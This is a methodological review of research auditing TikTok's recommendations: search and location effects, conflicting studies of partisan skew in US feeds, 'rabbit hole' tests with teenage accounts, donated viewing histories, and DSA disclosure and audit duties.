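Researchers should record blocked searches as well as the videos returned, because an audit that only counts harmful videos would miss the protection that blocking provides. Xue and colleagues found that TikTok sometimes blocked the English word "alcohol" for youth accounts but still returned results for the Italian "alcol".

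The evidence on location is stronger, although it comes from YouTube. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) used a pair of identical test accounts in each of three US and three South African cities. Over ten days in early 2023, the accounts sent 48 queries on topics that attract COVID-19 misinformation and collected 915,000 results. Misinformation made up 31.55% of the top ten results overall, and South African accounts received significantly more of it than US accounts. All the queries were in English, so language can't explain the difference, but YouTube could still have been drawing on different local videos in each country.

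A preliminary test by Jung and colleagues also shows how an audit can miss a real effect. YouTube personalised results by the accounts' IP addresses and ignored the location coordinates that the researchers' software supplied. If the researchers had changed only the coordinates, they would have wrongly concluded that location made no difference.

None of these audits isolates the effect of gender. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) describes earlier research in which demographics and location within the United States affected personalisation only after accounts had built up some viewing history. If TikTok's search works similarly, an audit using new accounts could miss an effect on established users.

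Real users' accounts have such histories, but audits that use them don't always find personalisation either. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) used volunteers' YouTube accounts to send fixed queries about election misinformation. Yan and Wu report that it found no evidence of personalisation in the search results. They also cite a 2019 audit of Google News in which only nine of 50 queries showed measurable personalisation. A null result for one set of queries may therefore not hold for another.

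### What a collection of videos represents

Researchers also use hashtags and keywords to build large collections of videos. The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* describes an analysis of about 48,000 TikTok videos from the February 2025 campaign. The far-right AfD was the most visible party in hashtags every day, mainly because of posts by ordinary users. This shows what people posted under those hashtags, but not that voters saw more about the AfD than about other parties.

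Suppose a hashtag has 60 videos about party A, with 1,000 views each, and 40 about party B, with 10,000 views each. Party A accounts for 60% of the videos but only 13% of the views. Even view counts don't show who watched, or whether people found a video through the feed, a search or a friend's link.

Hashtag use can also distort a collection. If one party's supporters tag their videos more consistently, that party will look more prominent even if both sides post equally often. *Harnessing big data hindered by bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) compared TikTok's research interface with manual collection and found that small changes to the selection rules matter too.

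Collecting search results avoids relying on hashtags, but the videos still differ from those in feeds. In Saffari and Pierri's data, a typical search result had roughly a tenth as many plays as a typical feed video. Most search results didn't contain any of the search terms, so a collection based on words in captions would miss much of what people find when they search for those words. To estimate what people saw, researchers could check how often the collected videos appear in viewing histories donated by a representative group of users.

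## Why studies of political content on TikTok reach different conclusions

Several teams have studied whether TikTok's feed favours a political side in the United States, and their answers seem to conflict. In an audit during the 2024 presidential campaign, the feed leaned towards the Republicans. In another, from January 2026, it leaned to the left. A third found that the feed contained hardly any politics.

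### A Republican skew in 2024

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 323 runs of test accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. It is separate from Ibrahim and Girmay's study of view counts. Accounts seeded with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts seeded with Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats.

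*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the study, describes the method in detail. Every week from 30 April 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts, each on its own Android phone with a false GPS position and a connection routed through the chosen state. They seeded three accounts per state with Democratic videos and three with Republican ones. They left the remaining three, all in Georgia, unseeded.

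On the first day, a seeded account watched up to 400 videos from eight channels that supported its party, for one minute each. It then spent six days on the For You feed, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each, whatever they were about. Its watching therefore signalled a political preference only during seeding. Political content jumped after seeding and then declined, but stayed well above the level for unseeded accounts.

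Three language models labelled the videos from their transcripts, and they decided by majority whether a political video supported or attacked a party. The researchers counted a video as Republican-aligned if it was pro-Republican or anti-Democratic, and as Democratic-aligned if it was pro-Democratic or anti-Republican. Only 22.8% of the distinct videos had an English transcript, but the researchers found a similar partisan mix in a large sample of the others.

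The reported gaps appear to be in percentage points. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. The gap is 8.4 percentage points, but the relative difference is about 145%. If these figures have the same denominator as the 7.5% gap, the difference in videos attacking an account's own party accounts for all of that gap.

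The preprint gives the number of runs as 381 in its introduction but 323 in its abstract and methods section, and the published article also gives 323. The researchers attempted 567 runs and had 323 left after excluding those cut short by bans or lost internet connections. They also matched Republican and Democratic accounts in the same state and week, compared the same number of videos from each, and dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos per account. The 381 probably comes from an earlier version of the analysis, because the introduction also reports gaps of 11.5% and 8.0%, while the abstract reports 11.8% and 7.5%.

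The skew is unlikely to be due to chance. Republican accounts received significantly more content from their own side in all three states, and the tests seem to have compared accounts rather than treating every video as independent.

### A left-leaning drift in 2026

Pecher and colleagues studied how feeds change over time, which they call drift. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Preference-aligned drift** is a change in how much of the feed matches any of an account's interests.
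- **Polarisation-topic drift** is a change in the balance between a polarising topic and a neutral one, in this case cooking.
- **Polarisation-stance drift** is a change in the balance between the two sides of a polarising topic.

In September 2025, the researchers seeded 32 accounts with cooking and a polarising topic, and another 32 with a polarising topic alone. The polarising topics were US politics, vaccination, climate change and the belief that the Earth is flat. All 64 accounts responded positively to cooking videos in their feeds. In January 2026, four more accounts showed an interest in both sides of US politics.

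The feeds adapted to the accounts' interests, but cooking videos dominated the feeds of accounts seeded with cooking. Among the accounts seeded with a polarising topic alone, the eight interested in US politics received 5,117 videos on it over 15 days. The corresponding totals were 735 for flat earth, 126 for vaccination and six for climate change. Popularity alone is unlikely to explain these differences, because vaccination and US politics both have very widely used hashtags. TikTok may limit topics that attract misinformation, but if so, the limits also affected accounts that supported vaccination, which received few videos on the subject.

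The accounts seeded with one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side, and the balance did not drift in either direction. The left-leaning result comes only from the four accounts that watched, liked and bookmarked videos from both sides. Pecher and colleagues score the balance from −1, when all the videos are left-leaning, to 1, when all are right-leaning. This corresponds to:

stance score = (R − L) / (R + L)

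Here R and L are the numbers of right- and left-leaning videos. The score moved from around −0.7 to around −0.8, so the left-leaning share rose from about 85% to 90%. Most of the imbalance was there from the start. The researchers suggest that political events at the time may have contributed.

### Hardly any politics

*Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much news and politics the feed contained. The study ran about 200 accounts during the 2024 election and collected 217,064 distinct videos. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received, on average, fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 political videos per browsing session. By contrast, politics dominated the feeds of the accounts that Pecher and colleagues seeded only with political content.

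The strength of the signals the accounts sent may explain much of this difference. Pecher and colleagues' accounts searched for political videos, watched them to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (Tomkins, Ge and Rothschild, 2025) shares two authors with Ge and colleagues' study and also used about 200 accounts during the 2024 campaign. Its accounts expressed an interest by following channels through a web browser. If Ge and colleagues' accounts did the same, TikTok may have received only a weak signal from them.

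Mosnar and colleagues later found that most follows made through the website were missing from TikTok's records, but following seems to have had some effect in 2024. Accounts that mostly followed news channels received an average of 18 campaign posts over almost four months, compared with 15 for accounts that followed no one and fewer than ten for accounts that mostly followed lifestyle influencers.

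### What could explain the opposite findings

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Pecher and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April to November 2024 | September 2025 and January 2026 | During the 2024 election |
| Seeding | Up to 400 videos from one party's channels | 25 videos from searches for each topic or side | Different levels of interest in news and politics |
| Behaviour after seeding | Watched every video for up to ten seconds | Watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos; skipped the rest | Some accounts engaged only with news and politics |
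| Labels | Which party a video supports or attacks | For or against right-wing politics | News and election-related politics |
| Outcome measure | Share of videos favouring each party | Change in the balance of topics and sides | News and political videos per session |
| Unit of analysis | Accounts in the main tests; single recommendations in some models | Half-hours of viewing, combined across accounts | Browsing sessions |

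The studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different outcomes. Ge and colleagues measured the amount of political content, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured its balance, and a feed can contain little politics and still lean to one side. The accounts also differed. Pecher and colleagues' left-leaning result comes from accounts interested in both sides, a group that Ibrahim and colleagues did not include.

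The studies are most comparable in their accounts seeded with a single side. Ibrahim and colleagues found a clear difference between Republican and Democratic accounts, while Pecher and colleagues found none, using only four accounts per side. If the 323 runs were spread evenly across the seven groups, the New York gap in same-party content was about 1.2 times the standard deviation between accounts. An audit with four accounts per side would detect a gap of that size only about 30% of the time, so Pecher and colleagues could have missed a Republican advantage that persisted into September 2025.

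The accounts' behaviour may have produced some of the left-leaning score of −0.7. If an account that liked videos from both sides happened to receive slightly more left-leaning videos at first, its likes could have increased the imbalance. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts could not reinforce an imbalance this way, because they treated every video alike after seeding.

Timing could matter just as much. A Democrat was president during the 2024 campaign and a Republican in January 2026. If attacks on the government are more common than attacks on the opposition, or hold viewers' attention better, the feed would lean right in 2024 and left in 2026 even if the recommender had no lasting bias toward either party. Pecher and colleagues' seeding may have strengthened this effect, because all their political search terms were about Donald Trump. TikTok's US provider also changed in January 2026, so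 the recommender may have changed too.

Researchers can still test whether the labels matter by applying one set of labels to the videos from both studies. They can also compare the different kinds of seeding and behaviour side by side in a new audit. But they can no longer isolate the effect of the date, because they cannot recreate the recommender, news and supply of videos from 2024. Repeating the same design before and after future changes of government would show whether the lean follows the party in power.

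### From a skewed feed to a biased recommender

Even a correctly measured skew does not prove that the recommender prefers a party. The ratio of Republican-aligned to Democratic-aligned videos in an account's feed can be written as:

R / D = supply ratio × appeal ratio × b

The supply ratio is the number of Republican-aligned videos available for each Democratic-aligned one. The appeal ratio compares the recommender's predictions of how likely the account is to engage with each kind. The last factor, b, is any extra weight a video receives because of its political side, and equals 1 if the recommender adds no such weight.

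An audit measures only the product of these factors. Suppose a feed contains 60 Republican-aligned videos for every 40 Democratic-aligned ones, a ratio of 1.5. If creators publish 20% more Republican-aligned videos and the account is 25% more likely to engage with them, those two factors alone produce that ratio, because 1.2 × 1.25 × b = 1.5 when b is 1.

Comparing Republican with Democratic accounts does not solve this problem, because the videos that favour each account's side come from different pools. The comparison also requires equally strong seeding on both sides. The researchers matched channels by followers and likes, but the Republican channels were more often run by independent creators and the Democratic ones by elected officials. TikTok might have treated someone who watched officials as interested in politics generally, and someone who watched independent creators as a committed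 partisan.

Running more accounts would not remove this difference, because every account on a side took its seeding videos from the same small set of channels. The Democratic accounts watched more seeding videos, around 340 to 380 on average compared with 310 to 320 for the Republican accounts, because some Republican channels had published fewer than 50 videos. The extra viewing should have strengthened their personalisation, so it is unlikely to explain why they received less content from their own side.

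#### The supply of videos

Tomkins and colleagues' data shows that the number of posts each campaign publishes can change which candidate a feed appears to favour. Their accounts, which had no party seeding, received 304 different posts from the campaign of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, and 214 from Trump's. But Harris's campaign had published about 1,095 posts and Trump's about 523, so the accounts received 28% of Harris's posts and 41% of Trump's.

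The 50 largest Democratic-aligned channels in Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint had published 83,703 videos, and the 50 largest Republican-aligned channels had published 48,642. This makes it less likely that the skew arose simply because Republicans published more. However, the totals are not limited to political videos or to the campaign, and omit smaller creators. Ge and colleagues found that ordinary users posted far more of the election-related videos the study's accounts received than news organisations did, so small creators could matter a great deal. To estimate supply, researchers would need a random sample of the political videos published each week.

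Supply also varies by topic. Republican-aligned videos were more likely to cover immigration and foreign policy, while Democratic-aligned videos were more likely to cover abortion. Of the partisan foreign-policy videos that Democratic accounts received, 58.9% were Republican-aligned. For Republican accounts, the share of Democratic-aligned videos was highest on abortion, at 25%. A recommender that responded to an interest in foreign policy but ignored partisan alignment could produce the 58.9% figure, because more of the available videos on that topic would be Republican-aligned.

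#### Popularity and predicted interest

Ibrahim and colleagues ran 48 simulations to test whether popularity could explain the Republican skew. In each one, they drew videos at random from those they had collected, favouring more popular ones. They used different measures of popularity, such as likes, comments, shares or the channel's followers, and some simulations gave older videos less weight. None of the simulations produced a Republican skew as large as the real one, and most measures produced a Democratic skew. Republican-aligned videos did better on four measures, but even the best combination of those four explained only 5.7% of the gap.

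These simulations are good evidence that TikTok did not simply show everyone the most popular videos. They are weaker evidence about personalised predictions, because a video's total likes do not show how long a Democratic viewer would watch it. Adjusting for likes could also hide some of the bias if TikTok had already shown one side's videos to more people, because those videos would have collected more likes.

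The researchers looked for signs that Democrats engaged more with Republican-aligned videos than Republicans did with Democratic-aligned ones, but found none in the comments. People on the opposing side wrote 10.3% of the comments on Republican-aligned videos and 13.4% on Democratic-aligned ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But someone can watch an infuriating video to the end without commenting, and TikTok would still register the viewing time.

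They also calculated how strong a hidden measure of engagement would have to be to explain the skew. Republican-aligned videos would need an advantage on that measure 9.4 times as large as their combined advantage in comments, likes, plays and shares. The researchers consider this unlikely. They may be right, but the calculation compares the hidden measure with public totals, which may reveal little about how particular viewers respond.

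It is less clear whether large channels were responsible. Democratic accounts received about 27% of the videos shown to seeded accounts from Trump's channel, while Republican accounts received only 15% of those from Harris's. According to the published article, the asymmetries were concentrated among Republican channels with a large reach. But in a statistical model in the preprint, videos from the largest channels were less likely than others to reach accounts seeded with the opposite side's content.

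#### Attacks on opponents

Both groups of accounts received more attacks on the opposing party than praise for their own, and the Republican skew was much larger among attacks than among supportive videos. If attacks keep people watching, a recommender designed to hold attention could show them to everyone. The party attacked more often would then be at a disadvantage.

The preprint's data contains 1,949 distinct anti-Democratic videos and 1,177 anti-Republican ones, a ratio of about 1.7. But Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own side 2.4 times as often as Republican accounts saw attacks on theirs, so supply would not explain the whole difference even if creators had published the videos in that ratio. Whether they did is uncertain, because TikTok had already selected these videos for the accounts. Official campaigns are not an obvious source of the imbalance, since Harris's team attacked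 Trump in 50% of its posts that Tomkins and colleagues' accounts received, and Trump's team attacked Harris in 54%.

The labels create another difficulty, because attacks on Democrats can also come from the left. The researchers counted anti-Democratic videos as Republican-aligned, which could include a left-wing activist's criticism of President Biden's policy on Gaza. Of the partisan videos about Gaza that Democratic accounts received, 56.9% were classified as Republican-aligned. The Democratic seeding channels included those of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, so some accounts may have received left-wing criticism of the party because it matched their history. Labelling the creator's politics separately from the target of the attack would show how often such criticism came from the left.

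#### Outcomes and intentions

After the preprint appeared, co-author Talal Rahwan told PsyPost that TikTok's algorithm "was not neutral" during the election. The team was more careful about the cause once the article was published. Dolan (2026) reports in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that co-author Yasir Zaki said the study documents "a pattern in outcomes, not intent". Rahwan added that it measures exposure and cannot show whether anyone changed their vote.

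Whether the study shows "bias" depends on whether the word refers to the outcome or the cause. The study provides strong evidence that Republican and Democratic accounts received unequal treatment, at least for new accounts with these seeding channels. The evidence that TikTok gave videos extra weight because of their political side is much weaker, because supply and predicted interest could still explain the skew. Investigators could use TikTok's internal records to distinguish these explanations, by comparing Republican- and Democratic-aligned videos with the same predicted engagement for the same user and checking whether the recommender ranked one side higher. They would also need to check the predictions against what users did, since a recommender that consistently overestimated interest in one side would favour it without any explicit political rule.

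## Whether feeds narrow, and whether test accounts resemble real users

In preliminary findings against TikTok, the European Commission claimed that the platform draws people into "rabbit holes". This claim is about how a feed changes over time, whereas a feed can favour one political side without changing. To test the claim, researchers need a measurable definition of a rabbit hole.

### Defining a rabbit hole

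Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) defines a rabbit hole as the narrowing of recommendations in the For You feed to one subject, on the assumption that it will provoke strong emotions and keep the user engaged. Outsiders can observe the narrowing but not the assumption. In measurable terms, a feed enters a rabbit hole if a topic's share rises after the user shows an interest in it, stays well above its share in a control account's feed, and leaves less room for other topics.

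People also use the term to mean that the videos become more extreme or that they harm the viewer. These are separate claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Possible measure | Can a test account observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| More videos on a topic | The topic's share of the feed, compared with a control account | Yes |
| Less variety overall | The number of different topics or hashtags | Yes |
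| More extreme videos | Human ratings of the videos on the topic, hour by hour | Yes, if raters agree on what is extreme |
| Harm to the viewer | Changes in people's mood, symptoms or behaviour | No |

A feed can show more of one topic, become less varied or become more extreme, and each can happen without the others. A feed that goes from 10% cooking and 30% travel to 30% cooking and 10% travel contains more cooking but is no less varied. If videos about self-harm replace advice on coping with depression, a feed becomes more extreme even though the share of mental health videos stays the same.

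Harm is the hardest thing to infer from a feed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* (2025) describes a woman who recognised herself in videos about ADHD, saw a doctor and received a diagnosis that she says changed her life for the better. Afterwards she could not get rid of the videos and found them increasingly untrustworthy. A test account could have recorded the same feed throughout, but that record would not have shown when the feed stopped helping her.

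### How quickly an interest takes over

Baumann and colleagues measured the first two changes in a study published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026. Between June and August 2024, they ran 42 test accounts with an interest in gaming, food or both. They counted an interest as detected by TikTok when the share of matching videos began to rise significantly. This happened after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. Most accounts reached that point within 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of browsing.

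About a third of the videos shown to the gaming accounts were still about other topics. After a gaming video, the next video was also about gaming 68.4% of the time, compared with 67% after an unrelated video, so the topic of the previous video made almost no difference. This fits a quick jump to a new share of gaming videos better than gradual narrowing. However, each account ran for only about a week, and Baumann and colleagues say that longer studies might find further increases or swings.

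To measure variety, the researchers divided the number of distinct hashtags an account was shown by the total number of hashtags. Accounts that received more matching videos had less varied hashtags. The correlation was −0.92 for gaming, −0.80 for food and −0.71 for both, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

The amplification alone could produce much of this correlation. Suppose each gaming video has two hashtags, "gaming" and one that no other video uses, while every other video has two unique hashtags. In a feed of 100 videos, distinct hashtags make up 85.5% of all hashtags used if 30 videos are about gaming and 65.5% if 70 are. The second feed is less varied only because it contains more gaming videos. Researchers could test whether the rest of the feed also narrowed by measuring variety among the videos that did not match the account's interest.

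The ratio also falls as any account watches more videos, because hashtags start to repeat. A proper test would compare accounts after the same number of videos and include accounts with no particular interest. TikTok removed the accounts of that kind during this study.

### Amnesty International's tests with teenage accounts

For *Driven into the Darkness*, Amnesty International worked with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute and AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates algorithms, to test what TikTok shows teenagers who take an interest in mental health. They set up 40 automated accounts registered as 13-year-olds, 20 in the United States and 20 in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the test ended, leaving 31 to analyse.

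Each account used the feed for just under an hour a day for ten days. It watched a video twice if the description contained a term from a set list, and otherwise skipped it. To avoid promoting harmful videos to other users, the accounts did not like, comment, search or follow. One group responded to 150 terms related to mental health, a second to 480 general terms such as "comedy", and a third to both lists. A fourth group started with the mental health list and switched halfway to 64 terms more closely linked to depression and self-harm.

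Amnesty International found that after five to six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were related to the topic and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as for accounts with only general interests. Researchers reviewed 540 videos by hand and classified 17% of those from the first hour and 44% of those from the tenth as potentially harmful. Amnesty acknowledges that it used too few accounts for statistical tests.

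In the group that switched lists, any increase in extreme videos could be partly due to the accounts' change in behaviour. A better test of whether TikTok escalates by itself would use one list throughout and have people rate how extreme the videos became.

The team also ran three accounts by hand, because a person can recognise a relevant video without hashtags. AI Forensics' *TikTok's Role in Youth Mental Health* (2023) reports that the account in the Philippines received its first mental health video within 67 seconds. The Kenyan account took longest, but after 20 minutes, 72% of its videos were about mental health struggles. With one account per country, these results cannot show that TikTok treats the countries differently.

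Amnesty International followed up in May 2025 with *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health*, then ran new tests in France for *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). In July and August 2025, a researcher operated three accounts registered as 13-year-olds, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping the others. All three accounts received sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. Within 20 minutes, their feeds were almost entirely about mental health, and within three hours, all three had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

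This is evidence that a 13-year-old's account can reach such videos quickly. There were no control accounts that skipped the sad videos, so it is weaker evidence of how much watching them contributed.

The researchers then exported one account's viewing history and replayed parts of it through ten new accounts. Sad videos made up almost 13% of the next recommendations when they were 4.9% of the history, and 16% when they were 7.6%. Amnesty International concludes that TikTok multiplies the share of such videos.

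The 4.9% appears to include skipped videos in its denominator. Since the account rewatched the sad videos and skipped most of the others, any recommender that follows a user's interests should return more than 4.9%. The increase from 13% to 16% is about 12 videos out of 402, which chance could easily produce. A better test would compare these accounts with ones that watched only harmless videos, but the study had just two of those. The response to videos about self-harm and suicide was weaker than the response to sad ones, so the replayed histories do little to support the claim that feeds become more extreme.

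Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds* reports TikTok's response that the experiment had "no regard for how real people use TikTok" and that 95% of the videos were unrelated to self-harm. The 95% figure is compatible with Amnesty International's highest figure of 21.4%, which also counts sad videos. The objection about real use is a fair one to any estimate of how many teenagers see such feeds, but it does not refute the finding that TikTok can respond to the behaviour tested by recommending harmful videos to a 13-year-old.

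### What a donated history contains

Data donation can show what real people receive. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) explains that the method also avoids relying on people's accounts of their own online behaviour, which can be unreliable, or on scraping, which tends to collect popular videos.

The viewing history in a TikTok download is a list of dates, times and links. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) used 100 such histories. They estimated how long someone had watched a video from the time until the next one began. This method doesn't work for the last video in a session, and it doesn't show whether someone was watching or had put the phone down.

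Researchers must then look up every video, and many are no longer available. Masood and colleagues obtained the content and details of about 70% of the videos in each history. The missing videos could include the most harmful ones if TikTok is more likely to have removed those. Only 66 of the 100 donors' files included a list of likes, and the lists were incomplete. The viewing histories can have gaps too. *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* found that 10% to 15% of the videos its automated accounts had watched were missing from their exported data.

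A history also omits the videos the feed could have shown but did not. If someone received 30 videos about depression in a day, the file does not show whether TikTok had few other suitable videos or ranked those 30 above hundreds of alternatives. The file does not include the predictions behind the ranking either.

Donors are not typical users either. Masood and colleagues paid participants $15 for a browsing study and another $15 for their data. Of the donors, 96% were aged 18 to 34, compared with about 70% of TikTok's users. None were over 44, and none were minors, the group regulators worry about most. The donors saw an average of 332 videos a day, whereas earlier research cited by Xue and colleagues found an average of about 90. Researchers also tend to exclude light users, because they can learn little from a short history about how a feed develops.

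### What real histories show about narrowing

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) estimated that TikTok exploits known interests in 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 videos a user sees. They analysed 220 data donors who had each seen at least 1,000 videos. A video counted as exploiting an interest if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end.

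A little over half of the videos met a condition. To see how often this happened by chance, the researchers shuffled the videos between users, and about 20% still did. Subtracting 20 from 50 gives the lower end of their range. Subtraction goes slightly too far, however, because chance matches matter only among videos that TikTok did not personalise. If x is the personalised share and the conditions detect all of it:

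x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 37.5%. The true share could be higher, because the conditions miss any personalisation that doesn't show up in hashtags, creators or follows.

The average share stayed level after the first 100 videos or so, which suggests that feeds did not keep becoming more personalised. But this is weak evidence about rabbit holes, because a feed that exploits ten interests equally would score the same as one devoted to a single interest. The average could also stay level even if a few users' feeds narrowed a great deal.

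Vombatkere and colleagues also found that the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the least personalised quarter. They conclude that likes are a main driver of personalisation. This reasoning is partly circular, because under their conditions every like creates new ways for a later video to count as personalised. If two people received identical feeds, the one who liked more videos would get the higher score.

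Masood and colleagues measured variety more directly. They sorted 2.65 million videos into 100 clusters, using a model that analyses images and sound. On a typical day, a user received videos from about 52 clusters but spent half of their viewing time on five. Around four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, the top five accounted for only 22% of viewing time. The researchers describe "micro-bubbles" that last for a session while the feed stays diverse in the long run.

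These results make it unlikely that most users' feeds settle permanently on a few kinds of video. They are less informative about harmful topics, because clusters such as "people talking into microphones" reflect how a video looks and sounds as much as what it is about. Someone could watch a video about depression every day, and each one could fall in a different cluster. Viewing time also depends on what the user chose to watch, so it does not show how narrow the recommendations were.

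A Washington Post analysis, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer in December 2025, examined a sensitive topic, mental health. Nearly 900 US TikTok users shared histories containing 14.8 million videos. The users were readers who had submitted their data, according to Online Journalism Awards' *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'*, so people worried about their feeds may be overrepresented. For each mental health video that a user had watched or skipped, the Post counted how many of the 50 videos before it and the 50 after it were also about mental health. It took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of watching one mental health video in full, compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics.

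TikTok called the method incomplete. The comparison has a weakness, because people may skip a topic just after seeing unusually many videos about it, and the number would then probably fall even if TikTok ignored the skip. Computer scientist Laura Edelson, who collaborated with the Post on parallel research, suggested that mental health may be sticky because people want to engage with it only sometimes. The Post could observe users' behaviour but not control it.

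### How artificial are test accounts?

| | Test accounts | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Videos a day | About 500 (Baumann and colleagues); 88 (Xue and colleagues) | 332 among paid donors (Masood and colleagues); about 90 in earlier research |
| Share of videos liked | About two thirds for gaming accounts (Baumann and colleagues); none (Amnesty International) | 3% to 14%, depending on the group (Vombatkere and colleagues) |
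| Interests | One or two, usually fixed | Many, changing from day to day (Masood and colleagues) |

Baumann and colleagues' gaming accounts liked almost five times as large a share of their videos as the most personalised group of real users did, so the accounts' feeds may have adapted faster than most people's would. In other audits, artificial behaviour could make the measured effect too small. Amnesty International's automated accounts liked no videos and missed relevant ones that lacked the right terms, and the accounts run by hand reached harmful videos sooner.

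Donated viewing histories show what real users saw but don't isolate why they saw it, which test accounts can do, though only for artificial behaviour. For example, Masood and colleagues found that the ten videos before a like resembled the liked video more than the ten after it did, and concluded that likes have little immediate effect. However, people may like a video because they have just seen several similar ones, and without the like, the feed might have moved away from the topic even faster. TikTok's website also loads 5 to 11 videos at a time, so the next few may have been chosen before the user liked the video. Comparing two test accounts with the same history, only one of which likes the video, would show the like's immediate effect for that history.

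### Combining real histories with test accounts

The simplest way to combine the methods is to base test accounts on measured behaviour. Xue and colleagues divided their accounts' 88 daily videos into four sessions because earlier research had found that people use TikTok in short bursts. Pecher and colleagues ran theirs for an hour a day, the average they give for real users. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) combined test accounts on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai with a survey of teenagers. Only 13% to 16% of older teenagers said they never interacted with videos, which supports giving the accounts a history of interactions. However, matching average behaviour does not make an account behave like any particular person.

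Replaying a real person's history comes closer. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, did this on YouTube with histories from a large panel of US users. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos that a user had watched. One then continued with the user's next 60, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always choosing YouTube's top suggestion. The researchers calculated:

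preference = partisanship of what the user watched − partisanship of what the rule selected

On average, users watched more partisan videos than they would have by following the recommendations under any of the three rules. The gap was largest for people who watched a lot of far-right content. When accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

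Calling this difference "preference" slightly overstates the users' own part in it, because earlier recommendations may have shaped what they wanted to watch. The method would also need adapting for TikTok, where people mostly watch or skip the next video instead of choosing from a list.

Two recent TikTok audits replayed watch histories, but neither used those of ordinary users. Kaplan and colleagues copied histories from their own test accounts to compare controls such as "Not Interested". *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* calls its source "real user watch history", but the user was a researcher following a rule.

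Researchers could next replay one donor's history on several accounts, have half the accounts watch mental health videos and half skip them, and compare the next 200 recommendations. Repeating this for many donors would show how the effect varies between people. The replayed histories would still lack deleted videos and possibly searches and likes, and the recommendations would come from videos available now, rather than those available to the donor.

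To find out whether a feed harms anyone, researchers would have to change what real people see, because even a test account that perfectly matched a real user could not show this. Masood and colleagues tested a browser extension that can alter feeds in this way, although for a different purpose. It secretly removed videos at random during one of two ten-minute sessions. When it removed 30%, the 34 participants rated their engagement at an average of 4.79 out of 7, against 5.26 for the full feed. Removing 5% made no significant difference in a group of 21. Researchers could use a similar tool to remove only videos about depression for some volunteers and a random selection for others, then track their mood over several weeks.

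## What platforms must disclose, assess and have audited

Outsiders can observe a TikTok feed, but the company holds the predictions, weights and internal experiments that would explain it. The DSA requires very large platforms to disclose some of this information, either publicly or only to an auditor or regulator.

| Duty | Who sees the result | How detailed it must be | What it leaves unknown |
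|---|---|---|---|
| State the recommender's main parameters (Article 27) | Everyone, in the terms and conditions | The most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, in plain language | The exact weights, and what any user receives |
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | Every user | At least one such option for each recommender | How many people use it, and how it changes what they see |
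| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Regulators in full; the public in a version that may have gaps | How severe and likely the risks are, and what the platform does about them | How often users encounter the harm, unless the platform measures it |
| Commission an independent audit (Article 37) | Regulators in full; the public in a version that may have gaps | An opinion on whether the platform met its obligations, with reasons | What users see, unless the auditor tests it |
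| Publish reports (Article 42) | Everyone | User numbers and moderation figures twice a year; risk and audit reports every year | Anything the platform leaves out as confidential |
| Give regulators data and explanations (Articles 40(1) and 40(3)) | The Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator where the platform has its EU base | The data they need to check compliance, and the design, logic, functioning and testing of the algorithms | Almost everything, for the public |

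TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so its coordinator is the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

### Explaining the feed and switching off profiling

Article 27 covers all online platforms except those of small companies. It does not require them to publish weights, which limits what users can learn from their explanations. In the earlier weighted-sum example, the user is more likely to finish video A but more likely to like video B. B ranks first only if a like counts more than about 2.2 times as much as a finished view. If TikTok said only that likes matter more than finished views, nobody outside the company would know which video came first.

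TikTok's outline of its recommender omits how the system combines its predictions. It is hard to judge whether such an outline is detailed enough, because the DSA does not define "most significant" criteria or "plain and intelligible" language. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) notes that platforms and auditors have had to interpret these terms themselves.

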